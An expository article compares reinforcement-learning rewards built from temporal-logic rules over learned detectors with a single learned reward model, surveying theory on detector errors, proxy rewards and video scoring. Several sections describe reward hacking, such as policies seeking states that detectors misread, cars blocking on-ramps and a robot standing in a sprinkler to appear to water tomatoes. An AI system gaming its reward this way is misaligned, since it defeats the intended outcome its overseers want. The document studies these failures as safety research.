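# Temporal Rules over Learned Detectors Versus a Single Learned Reward Model

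## The two reward designs and the disagreement between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γ^k of its value. Someone has to write the reward function or obtain it from data, and training doesn't account for anything the function leaves out.

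In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward. A robot that moves boxes has no score, and its designers may not be able to write one in terms of camera pixels. They can instead train a single reward model, which maps a whole behaviour, or each step of it, to a score without separately named parts. Or they can train several small detectors, each of which classifies one yes-or-no fact, and combine their outputs using an explicit rule about what must happen, in what order, and what must never happen. Rubrics, the checklists used in language-model training, are closely related to this second design. The disagreement is about what the explicit rule adds, which is not obvious because the detectors are learned too.

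### A rule with a memory

A standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many tasks need a reward that also depends on earlier history, which is called a non-Markovian reward. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing it again. The reward is due only once the whole sequence is complete, but a closed freezer looks much the same before and after.

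The reward machine supplies the missing memory. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, the machine takes propositions as its input, that is, yes-or-no statements about a moment such as "the drawer is open". For a finite set P of propositions, a simple reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ), where

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts;
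- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode;
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set of propositions that are true now;
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function, which gives the number to pay out.

The current machine state summarises what the agent has done so far. A policy that takes both the environment state and the machine state as input therefore needs no other record of the past and can be trained with ordinary learning algorithms.

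The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P, which is not part of the tuple, connects propositions to the world. It takes a state, an action and the next state and returns the propositions that hold. In most published work, L is ordinary code that queries a simulator. When L is learned, it consists of all the detectors, and a detector error occurs whenever one of them gives the wrong truth value for its proposition.

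Suppose a robot with one gripper is told to "pick up the red box, then the green box, and never drop either". *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated robot arm a similar task, picking up a red, a blue and a green box in that order; the ban on dropping is added here. The task needs three propositions. *Red* means that the gripper is holding the red box off the table, *green* means the same for the green box, and *dropped* means that a box has just fallen from the gripper. The machine has two working states, "waiting for red" and "waiting for green", and two terminal states, "done" and "failed". If *dropped* is true in either working state, the machine moves to "failed" and gives no reward. Otherwise, *red* moves it from the first working state to the second, *green* then moves it to "done" with a reward of 1, and any other input leaves the state unchanged.

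| Step | What happens | True propositions | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper approaches the red box | none | waiting for red | 0 |
| 2 | The gripper lifts the red box | *red* | waiting for green | 0 |
| 3 | The gripper sets the red box down | none | waiting for green | 0 |
| 4 | The gripper lifts the green box | *green* | done | 1 |

Suppose that at step 3 the red box slips and lands on its corner. With a correct detector, the label is *dropped*, the machine moves to "failed" and the episode ends with 0. If the detector misses the fall, the label at step 3 is empty, as in the table, and the robot still receives a reward of 1. If the detector reports a fall during a gentle placement, a good run loses its whole reward. One wrong label is enough to cause either error, and a longer trace (the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode) has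 more steps at which a wrong label can occur.

### From formulas to machines

Drawing machines by hand gets tedious, and designers often prefer to write a formula. Linear temporal logic adds the time operators ◇ ("at some point") and □ ("at every point") to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The box instruction becomes ◇(*red* ∧ ◇*green*) ∧ □¬*dropped*. Camacho and colleagues convert formulas like this one, read over finite traces, into reward machines in two steps. An algorithm first converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a sequence of labels. The second step attaches a reward to the accepting states. If the designer has several formulas with a reward for each, the construction runs their automata side by side and adds up the rewards. Automata with m₁, …, mₙ states yield a reward machine with at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. In the worst case, the automaton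 from the first step is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Camacho and colleagues point to tools that work well in practice.

Compiling the box formula literally produces a different machine from the hand-drawn one in the table. The formula remains true after the green box is in the air, so the compiled machine gives a reward of 1 again at every further step until a box falls. The hand-drawn machine gives the reward once and stops, so dropping the green box one second later does not change the reward. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to their own example, a robot that fetches coffee, to avoid rewarding it a second time. At least one of the two box machines must differ from what the speaker meant. Such a mismatch is a specification gap, in which the rule omits or misstates something people want, even when every detector is right.

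Reward machines are also limited in what they can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can only distinguish histories that regular expressions can describe, so it cannot, for instance, base a reward on an unlimited count of visits to a state. Full temporal logic can also state requirements over sequences that never end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts the inability to do so as a limit of reward machines, and *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) proposes an extended machine to express such requirements. These limits matter little for a task that finishes when two boxes have left the table.

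### One model for the whole behaviour

The best-known recipe for a single reward model comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and indicates which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. A neural network r̂ assigns a reward to each step, and the sum over a clip is the clip's score. The training procedure treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the person's choice:

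P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the summed rewards of the clips. If a gentle placement scores 2 and a fall scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person prefers the placement. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person really made, here about 0.31, and training pushes it down over all recorded comparisons. Meanwhile the agent trains on r̂, produces new behaviour, and the person receives fresh clips to compare. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people go on making mistakes even when the difference is plain.

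Other single models learn from judgments of finished attempts. *RoboJev* (2026) adapts a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, using one success-or-failure label for each robot trace. *RoboReward* (2026) trains its model to take a task description and a video and return one score from 1 to 5 for the end of the episode. *Robometer* (2026) combines several signals: which of two videos shows more progress, the progress at each frame on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the attempt has succeeded.

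For the boxes, the training data might be a few hundred videos of attempts, each labeled as a success or a failure, or pairs of videos labeled with a preference. No label would mention red, green or falling. Given the trace in the table, the model might output a single success probability of 0.9, or progress values that climb from 0.1 to 0.95. If the box slipped, the number would ideally be low, but if it were high, there would be no separate output showing whether the model had detected the fall.

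Whether a single reward model can reward the right runs depends heavily on how much of the past it takes in. At step 4 the camera shows a green box in the gripper and a red box on the table. That picture is the same whether the robot placed the red box, dropped it or never touched it, so a model that scores one frame at a time cannot reward the right runs. Christiano and colleagues used the current observation and action for their simulated robots and the last four observations for Atari games, and they point out that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes a similar approach with camera images, using a recurrent network to compress a series of observations before predicting the reward. A single model with a history can therefore represent order as a reward machine does, but it has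 to learn from examples the order that is written into the reward machine.

The formal boundary between the designs is also not sharp. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. In their general definition, a machine state may assign reward using an arbitrary function of the environment state, which could be a neural network. In practice, the designs differ in how much of the judgement is in named parts that someone can inspect.

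### The relocation objection

A critic can accept all of this and still raise the relocation objection, which is that learned propositions move the specification problem into the detectors without solving it. Deciding whether a box that left the gripper two centimetres above the table was dropped or put down is harder than writing down that red comes before green, and the machine relies entirely on an unverified classifier for that decision. A robot with one gripper has to let go of the red box on every successful run, so the difficult case isn't rare. If the task involves patients or customers instead of boxes, the propositions become "harmed" and "agreed to", and competent people disagree about these even with the full record in front of them. There may then be no agreed true value against which to measure a detector error, and the formula □¬*harmed* is only as good as the classifier for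 *harmed*.

A stronger form of the objection is that the formal rule does harm by making the classifier seem more reliable than anyone has shown it to be. Camacho and colleagues prove that the compiled machine pays exactly the reward the formulas prescribe, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that one of their learning methods converges to an optimal policy when the agent keeps its value estimates in a table. Both results take the labelling function as given, so they would hold even if *dropped* fired at random. An overseer who sees a formula, an automaton and a convergence proof may well assume that the whole system is rigorous, although the proofs don't show that the labels are correct. A line reading "never dropped: satisfied" looks like a finding, whereas a neural network's score of 0.7 at least looks like an estimate. A yes-or-no label also discards the classifier's uncertainty before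 the rule is applied. Training can then exploit the classifier's errors. If it misses falls behind the red box, a policy that lets boxes fall there loses no reward, and if that route is quicker, training will favour it. That would be reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward it is trained on while the intended outcome gets worse.

The supporters of this argument's premises are mostly people who build reward machines. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) calls accurate evaluation of propositions unrealistic in many real settings and warns that the agent's estimate of the machine state may quickly diverge from the true state and cause unintended behaviour. In its example, a mining agent mistakes another mineral for gold, heads for the depot and fails the task. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*,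 describe real labelling functions as inherently noisy and add that detection errors produce the wrong machine when an algorithm learns the machine itself from labelled traces. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that a labelling function requires expert work for each environment and task, and that without a suitable one a reward machine cannot express even a simple reward for reaching a particular place.

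Both papers, however, treat the matter as an engineering problem. Parac and colleagues have the agent keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one state, as the usual method does. Krug and Neider replace the labels with formulas that apply directly to the observed state. The claim about unearned authority goes much further, because it concerns how human overseers react to formal notation, and so it needs evidence about human overseers.

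### The reply

The defenders' best answer is that the single model also has to judge "dropped". Any reward that follows the instruction must distinguish a fall from a placement. A model trained on success labels does so implicitly, mixing the distinction with colour, order and whatever else correlated with success in the training videos. So the detectors did not create the difficulty. The machine handles the order and the "never" by rule, since neither needed to be learned, and leaves the rest to detectors small enough to examine.

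An engineer can inspect, test and reuse the detectors and the rule separately, which a single score does not allow. She can read the machine in the table and notice, before any training, that it ignores a drop after the green box is up. She can run the *dropped* detector on two hundred falls and two hundred placements to get separate rates for missed falls and false alarms. If placements near the table's edge cause false alarms, she can retrain that detector and leave the other two alone. If a single model fails on one attempt in ten, she knows the failure rate but has no obvious place to start fixing it. She can also reuse the detectors in a new rule, such as "green first, then red", without any new labels. Li and colleagues count 2^(2^n) logically distinct conditions for n propositions, or 256 for three, before considering order in time.

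Many papers take this position. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, proposed temporal logic as a remedy for reward hacking, giving the example of a cleaning robot that makes a mess to earn the reward for clearing it up. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* says that translating formal specifications into rewards makes reinforcement learning "programmable, transparent, explainable, and trustworthy". Camacho and colleagues recommend formal languages because they are compositional, meaning that the parts of a formula determine the meaning of the whole. Parac and colleagues, who also warn about noise, hold that a reward machine's structure is interpretable and can help transfer a policy to related tasks.

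Much of this praise, though, is for machines whose labels came from code. The 2016 paper builds its formulas from conditions such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2", which a program computes from known coordinates without a classifier. Li and colleagues say that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-designed evaluators for its symbols. Their own work is an exception, because they train the labelling function on labelled traces and then run any machine on its output. Of the defenders, they also come closest to conceding the objection, writing that a formal language is unambiguous only over its vocabulary and that "ambiguity in the propositions themselves remains a concern".

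Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a task is difficult. One of the gridworld tasks in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* asks the agent to visit six coloured objects, always red before blue and blue before green. Whether a square holds a red object is easy to detect and nearly all the difficulty is in the ordering, so the reply looks strong. The objection looks strong for "never harm the patient", which has hardly any temporal structure to write down. The box task falls in between, because its order is easy to specify but the action its verb describes is harder to detect.

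### What "better" could mean

The question of whether learned detectors under a temporal rule beat a single learned reward model combines at least four questions, which may have different answers.

One point of disagreement is how much data each design needs, and the different units make careless comparisons easy. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons at three to five seconds each, or roughly 35 to 58 minutes of answering. Li and colleagues start from traces in which every state is labelled with the value of every proposition, which a hand-written function did in their simulator. Labelling three propositions by hand over a hundred steps would take 300 judgements, most of them trivial, whereas labelling the whole trace as a success or failure takes one. But the proposition labels can be reused for every later task that uses the same propositions, including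 tasks that no trace completes. For example, none of their robot traces involves more than one box, so a single model trained on them to predict the reward for picking up all three would have only zeros as training targets.

Fidelity under optimisation is how well the reward still tracks the intended outcome after a policy has trained hard against it. Accuracy on recorded videos doesn't measure this. The best model in *RoboReward* is off by 0.665 points on average on a five-point scale, but only on videos that already exist. A policy in training produces new ones, and it produces more of whatever scores well. *RoboJev* reports a success detector but doesn't test it in policy training. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the policy trained kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In principle, the owner of a *dropped* detector could do the same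 by collecting fresh labels during training.

The two designs can also be compared by how easy they are to audit and test. The useful measure is whether a person with the rule and the detectors finds more faults, or finds them sooner, than a person with a single model and a set of scored videos. The length of the design isn't enough to judge this, though a machine with four states is plainly shorter than a neural network with millions of weights. Reading the rule can expose a gap in the specification, but to find a detector error, someone has to assemble the right test cases and know the true answers. Even if an auditor does both well, a policy may still be able to exploit the reward.

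Finally, reuse has two benefits. The detectors can be used in new rules, as when "green first" replaces "red first". The agent's experience can also be reused within one rule, because the learning algorithm can inspect the machine. Suppose the robot lifts the green box too early. This earns nothing in the state "waiting for red", but the machine shows that the same movement would have earned 1 in "waiting for green", and the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues gives both versions to the learner. The robot can therefore make progress on the second half of the task before it has managed the first. This speeds up learning whether or not the labels are accurate, so a faulty *dropped* detector would make the robot learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

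## What theory says about detectors under a temporal rule

### Two ends of one range

Each of the two designs can represent the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition allows a machine state to output any reward function, so a single reward model is easy to turn into a reward machine. Given a learned model r̂(s, a, s′), the machine has one state u₀, every input leads back to u₀, and δᵣ(u₀) = r̂. This machine ignores propositions and has no memory, and its reward is the network's output. If the model also depends on the past, the construction still works as long as s contains the history or a recurrent network's summary of it.

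The conversion also works in reverse. Together, the machine and a labelling function L̂ made of learned detectors map a history to a series of rewards, just as a history-reading reward model does. This combination has the structure of a recurrent network with a hand-written memory update and trainable weights only in L̂.

The two designs differ little in expressive power. A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, but it doesn't need to if episodes have a maximum length. If the states and actions are also finite, there are only finitely many histories, and a machine with one state per history can assign any reward. Nobody could read such a machine, however, which would remove the main reason to use one. A large enough recurrent network can imitate any particular machine together with its detectors.

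The dispute is therefore about the restriction that a small machine imposes, and whether people can use that restriction when they inspect the reward. Under a simple reward machine, two traces with the same sequence of labels get the same reward. If the box robot sets the red box down gently in one trace and slams it down upright in another, no rule over *red*, *green* and *dropped* can reward them differently, though a single model trained on human judgements could. The restriction also means that the machine never rewards green before red as long as the labels are right, whatever the training data looked like. A defender has to argue that the restriction excludes more bad rewards than good ones, and a critic can reply that L̂ still has to make the hardest judgements.

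### Why an ordered task needs memory

A reward that depends only on the current step is the same for lifting the green box whether or not the red one was lifted first. Rewards collected along the way don't make up the difference, and a small example shows why.

Suppose an agent starts at a hub and has time for two round trips, each taking two steps, to place A or place B. The task is to visit A first, then B. Let a and b be the discounted rewards that the agent collects on one trip to each place. The order AB earns a + γ²b and the order BA earns b + γ²a. The difference is (1 − γ²)(a − b), so AB earns more than BA only if a is larger than b. But then going to A twice earns a + γ²a, more than AB earns. No choice of a and b makes the correct order the best, and without discounting AB and BA always tie.

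A model that takes the history as input avoids the problem because it can withhold the reward for B until the agent has visited A. Li and colleagues used a recurrent network to give their single-model baselines this ability. A reward machine provides it by adding the machine state to what the agent observes. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that treating each pair of environment state and machine state as one state of a larger environment leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The hub then becomes two states, "A not yet visited" and "A visited", and the agent earns the reward for going to B only from the second.

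### What the counting argument shows

Five propositions can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A logical condition on one moment specifies which combinations satisfy it, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible conditions. In general, training n detectors makes 2^(2^n) conditions available. Rules about order add more possibilities. The box machine has two working states, eight possible labels in each and four possible next states, so three detectors already allow 4¹⁶ = 2³² different transition tables.

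The argument assumes the vocabulary is adequate. If no detector responds to a box landing hard, none of the four billion conditions does either. The argument also assumes each detector stays accurate on combinations that were rare in its training data. A *red* detector trained on scenes with one box might fail when a green box partly hides the red one, and the error would affect every condition that mentions *red*.

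The figure of 2³², or about four billion, possible conditions also overstates the design's advantage. Suppose an engineer had five perfect detectors and wanted to learn a condition from examples instead of writing it down. One success label for each of the 32 combinations would be enough, because choosing among 2³² possibilities takes only 32 bits. A single model likewise needs to learn just one function for one task, although it also has to find the relevant features in the images. Decomposition helps most when there are many tasks or when examples of a particular task are scarce. Even then, a single model that takes a task description as input can share features between tasks, so it is unfair to compare five detectors with four billion separate models.

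Composition is also exact only for the labels. If the detectors for "red" and "triangle" are both right, so is their conjunction. Estimates of how close the agent is to satisfying a condition don't combine exactly, and agents often need such estimates because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to find by chance. Li and colleagues train one value function for each proposition and one for its negation, then take the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". An agent between a red circle and a green triangle gets high values for both "red" and "triangle", so the minimum is high even if the nearest red triangle is far away. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "trades expressivity for modularity" and introduces approximation error.

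### How detector errors add up

Suppose that each detector wrongly reports its event on 1% of steps, that the errors are independent, and that an episode lasts 200 steps. If the rule gives a reward when one event is detected at any step, a single false report is enough to trigger it. The chance of at least one false report in an episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87, so a robot that does nothing gets the reward in most episodes.

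For three events in order, the machine advances whenever the detector it is waiting for misfires, at most once per step. A robot that does nothing reaches the end if this happens on at least three of the 200 steps. Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two misfires gives

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ − 19,900 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.32.

A "never X" clause fails at the first false report of X. This again happens with probability 0.87, but here it penalizes a robot that did everything right.

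| Steps in the episode | One event falsely credited, or "never X" falsely tripped | Three events in order falsely credited |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Requiring events to occur in order protects well against chance errors in short episodes but very little in long ones. Keeping the chance of a false alarm on a "never" clause below 5% over 200 steps requires an error rate of about 0.026% per step, or one step in 3,900. Missed detections matter less when an event lasts several steps. If a detector misses a lifted box on 10% of steps and the box stays up for five steps, it misses the whole lift only once in 100,000 times, assuming errors are independent. With the same miss rate, it misses 10% of falls that last a single step.

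A single model that judges the whole trace once makes one decision instead of 200, so its false-positive rate stays at 1%. It loses this advantage if the training program queries it after every frame to check whether the task is done. A designer of a reward machine can also filter the labels. Requiring three consecutive reports before an event counts would cut the false-credit probability for one event from 0.87 to about 0.0002.

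All these figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent, but a neural network gives the same output every time it receives the same image. A 1% error rate on test images can mean that the detector misreads one kind of image every time. A policy that finds one state that each detector always misreads can visit those states in order and collect the reward in every episode, so the probabilities 0.87 and 0.32 both become 1. The filter doesn't prevent this, because the policy can stay in each state for three steps. Under a "never" clause, the policy can look for a state in which the detector always misses the violation. Correlated errors are also a problem for methods that track a probability for each machine state.

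### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The concern that training will push an agent toward such states predates most work on reward machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that sophisticated rewards must refer to abstract concepts, and that a learned reward over many dimensions can be hacked if its values are pathologically high along even one of them. Later theory treats any reward used in training as a proxy for the true reward and analyses how far optimising the proxy can go wrong.

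Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice to clean each room is deterministic. If the robot can choose at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

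Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The same condition applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues argue that, for policies with memory, two rewards that never rank two policies in opposite orders must order all policies alike. Under two such rewards, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between these two policies can give every intermediate value under each reward, depending on the weight. If a third policy matched one mixture under the first reward and a different mixture under the second, a mixture between those two would beat it under one reward and lose to it under the other,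 so the rewards would disagree. Skalse and colleagues confine their theorems to finite environments and rewards without memory, but this argument uses only averages over episodes, so it applies both to a neural network that scores histories and to a reward machine with learned detectors.

An imperfect detector can still rank policies correctly. Suppose a detector gives one verdict at the end of the episode, with a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f that don't depend on anything the robot did. If the robot truly succeeds with probability p, it receives the reward with probability f + (1 − m − f)p. This rises with p whenever m + f is below 1, so every policy keeps its rank. The harmful errors are those that vary with the robot's behaviour, and a detector's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors vary in this way.

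The theorem only rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking for either design, unless the proxy already ranks every policy correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the theorem's definition "particularly strict", and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict. The definition counts a pair of policies even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike.

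### Low average error and what training does to it

A reward that is accurate on average may not limit the loss after training, because the trained policy may spend more time in situations where the reward is wrong. Let ε be the reward's average error on test data, and let C be the largest factor by which the policy visits any situation more often than the test data did. The reward's average error in the situations the policy visits is then at most C × ε. If a detector always misreads 1% of situations and the policy spends all its time there, C is 100 and the bound is 1, so it gives no protection. If the policy reaches situations that are absent from the data, C has no limit.

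Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a finer version. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation r above zero on the states and actions which that policy visits. They count it as reward hacking if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, their theorem reads

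true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from those of the base policy. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.43. If χ² is 10, the bound is −0.42 and guarantees no improvement. A policy that spends all its time where the base policy spent 1% has a χ² of 99, and its proxy gain would have to exceed 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem promised anything. Where the base policy never goes, the theorem doesn't apply, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the true reward there can be arbitrarily poor.

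Laidlaw and colleagues mean their definition to cover both hand-written and learned proxies, and a reward machine with detectors is part hand-written and part learned. For an ordered task, the state has to include both the machine state the detectors report and the true machine state. Their experiments include close matches for the two ways such a machine can fail, detector errors and specification gaps. In one gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees every tomato as watered. This works like a detector error in a single place. Unrestricted training on the proxy cut the true reward from 5.86 under the base policy to 2.35, while training with a penalty on χ² raised it to 9.17. A traffic simulator provides the other case, which resembles a specification gap. The proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes, so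 the trained cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why training on a proxy often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, which can lower the true reward. The true reward dropped in this way in 19.3% of their experiments, which paired randomly generated rewards in small environments.

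A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can avoid the drop by stopping once the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour becomes too small. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Testing the detectors one at a time doesn't reveal the angle, because the angle also depends on how the rule combines their errors and on what the rule leaves out. Karwowski and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best possible one after early stopping. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparisons with the optimum cannot separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They propose the value obtained with no agent as the dividing line. A robot that lifts only the red box and a robot that breaks both boxes both fall short of the optimum, but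 the first may still be useful, while the second is worse than having no robot.

### Bounded payouts and the direction of errors

One difference between the designs comes from the size of the rewards. In language-model training, developers often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the base model produces an output with a spurious reward of one million once in 10¹² attempts. Raising that frequency to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average reward and less than 0.0002 to the KL divergence, without making the policy more useful. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent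 of true usefulness, loosening the penalty enough can make the policy arbitrarily useful in their model, which sets no upper limit on usefulness.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 once and then stops is bounded. If the base policy gets false credit in 1% of episodes, raising that rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats, which is large enough for a KL penalty to discourage. But a single model that outputs a success probability or a score from 1 to 5 is also bounded, so this benefit doesn't require detectors. Kwa and colleagues also found that the open language reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed, although they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

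A bound on the reward doesn't stop a policy from getting the maximum without completing the task. When the machine gives a single reward for success, a falsely credited run gets the same reward as a real success, so discounting favours whichever comes sooner. With γ = 0.99, a false success after 10 steps is worth about 0.90, while a real one after 50 steps is worth about 0.61.

Smaller overestimates of the reward can also harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which makes an output more likely when its reward is above the current average. If a bad output is common at the start and gets a middling reward, training can stall near it even though the best output still scores higher. A reward machine that gives partial credit for each stage could cause such a stall with one false positive at an early stage. Two detectors with the same error rate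 can therefore affect training quite differently, depending on which mistakes they make and how likely the starting policy is to trigger them.

### What a restricted form buys

Most of these theorems treat the reward as an arbitrary function, so they don't account for any benefit from a readable structure. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring that benefit. They train a policy against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation to the proxy. In a second version, they allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible worst cases, and the resulting policy did best when the test rewards were built from those features. The weights of the worst-case reward also show which features a policy is most vulnerable on.

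The advantage shrank when the true reward used features that training had left out. In the traffic task, commute time replaced speed, and in a pandemic simulation the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. The policy trained without the assumption about features lost little in these tests. Liu and colleagues' numbers don't carry over to a reward machine with detectors, because they use exact features and weighted sums, whereas the reward machine has noisy propositions and a temporal rule. But a reward machine also depends on its vocabulary. A rule over *red*, *green* and *dropped* constrains the order of the boxes and forbids falls, but it has no proposition for a scratched table, and better detectors for those three would not add one.

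## Scoring recorded video with detectors and temporal logic

One way to compare the two designs is to have both score existing recordings. No policy trains against the scores, so nothing steers the recordings toward either scorer's mistakes. In the bound C × ε, such experiments estimate ε, the average error on test data, but not C, the factor by which training can magnify that error.

A group at the University of Texas at Austin has run most of these experiments, on three tasks: finding events in driving footage, rating generated videos against their text prompts, and answering questions about long videos. In each task, a vision model supplies the propositions and a temporal formula combines them.

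### From a sentence to a satisfaction probability

*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeuS-V, a scorer for programs that generate short videos from written prompts. A language model lists the propositions in a prompt and then writes a temporal formula over them. It does this four times per prompt, once each for the objects, their positions, their actions and the scene as a whole. For the box task, the whole-scene formula might be ◇(*red* ∧ ◇*green*) ∧ □¬*dropped*.

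NeuS-V then goes through the video in windows of three frames. For each window and each proposition, it prompts InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, with a yes-or-no question about whether the proposition is present. It uses the probability the model assigns to its answer as a raw confidence.

Raw confidences are often too high, so the next step calibrates them. Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, an earlier paper from the same group, give an explicit rule. A raw confidence y becomes 0 below a lower threshold and 1 above an upper one. In between it becomes

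1 / (1 + exp(−k(y − y₀))),

with k and y₀ fitted to data. Sharan and colleagues set their threshold using 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions, some of them true pairs and the others made by attaching a random caption. Random captions are mostly easy to reject, so a threshold that works on them may not suit the difference between a box set down and a box dropped. Calibration also never reverses the order of two confidences. If a detector is as confident about placements as about falls, no choice of k and y₀ will separate them.

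The calibrated scores define a probabilistic automaton. For n propositions, each window gets up to 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of truth values. The probability of moving into a state is a product with one factor per proposition, which is the proposition's score if it is true in that state and one minus the score if it is false. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that a random path through the automaton satisfies the formula.

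Suppose a box video has three windows. *Red* scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and *green* scores 0, 0 and 0.8. The probability that *red* holds in at least one of the first two windows is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, so ◇(*red* ∧ ◇*green*) has probability 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74. If *dropped* scores 0.02 in every window, □¬*dropped* has probability 0.98³, and the whole formula has probability of about 0.69. With 100 such windows, however, the probability of □¬*dropped* falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, although no window looks like a fall. The lower threshold prevents this decay if it turns 0.02 into 0, but it also removes any real fall that the detector scores below the threshold.

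Finally, NeuS-V converts each satisfaction probability to its rank among a large sample of videos and averages the four results. The score therefore measures how a video compares with others, not the probability that it matches its prompt.

### The same detections with and without the rule

Choi and colleagues ran the comparison that best isolates the temporal rule, because their temporal-logic method and its main baselines used the same detections. The task was to find every frame belonging to an event such as "a pedestrian until a vehicle" in Waymo and NuScenes driving videos, and in synthetic videos they assembled from still photographs. Those baselines were language models, including GPT-4, that received a list of the objects detected in each frame and had to name the matching frames. The temporal-logic method scored 9–15% higher than GPT-4 on F1, which combines the share of retrieved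 frames that are correct with the share of correct frames that are retrieved.

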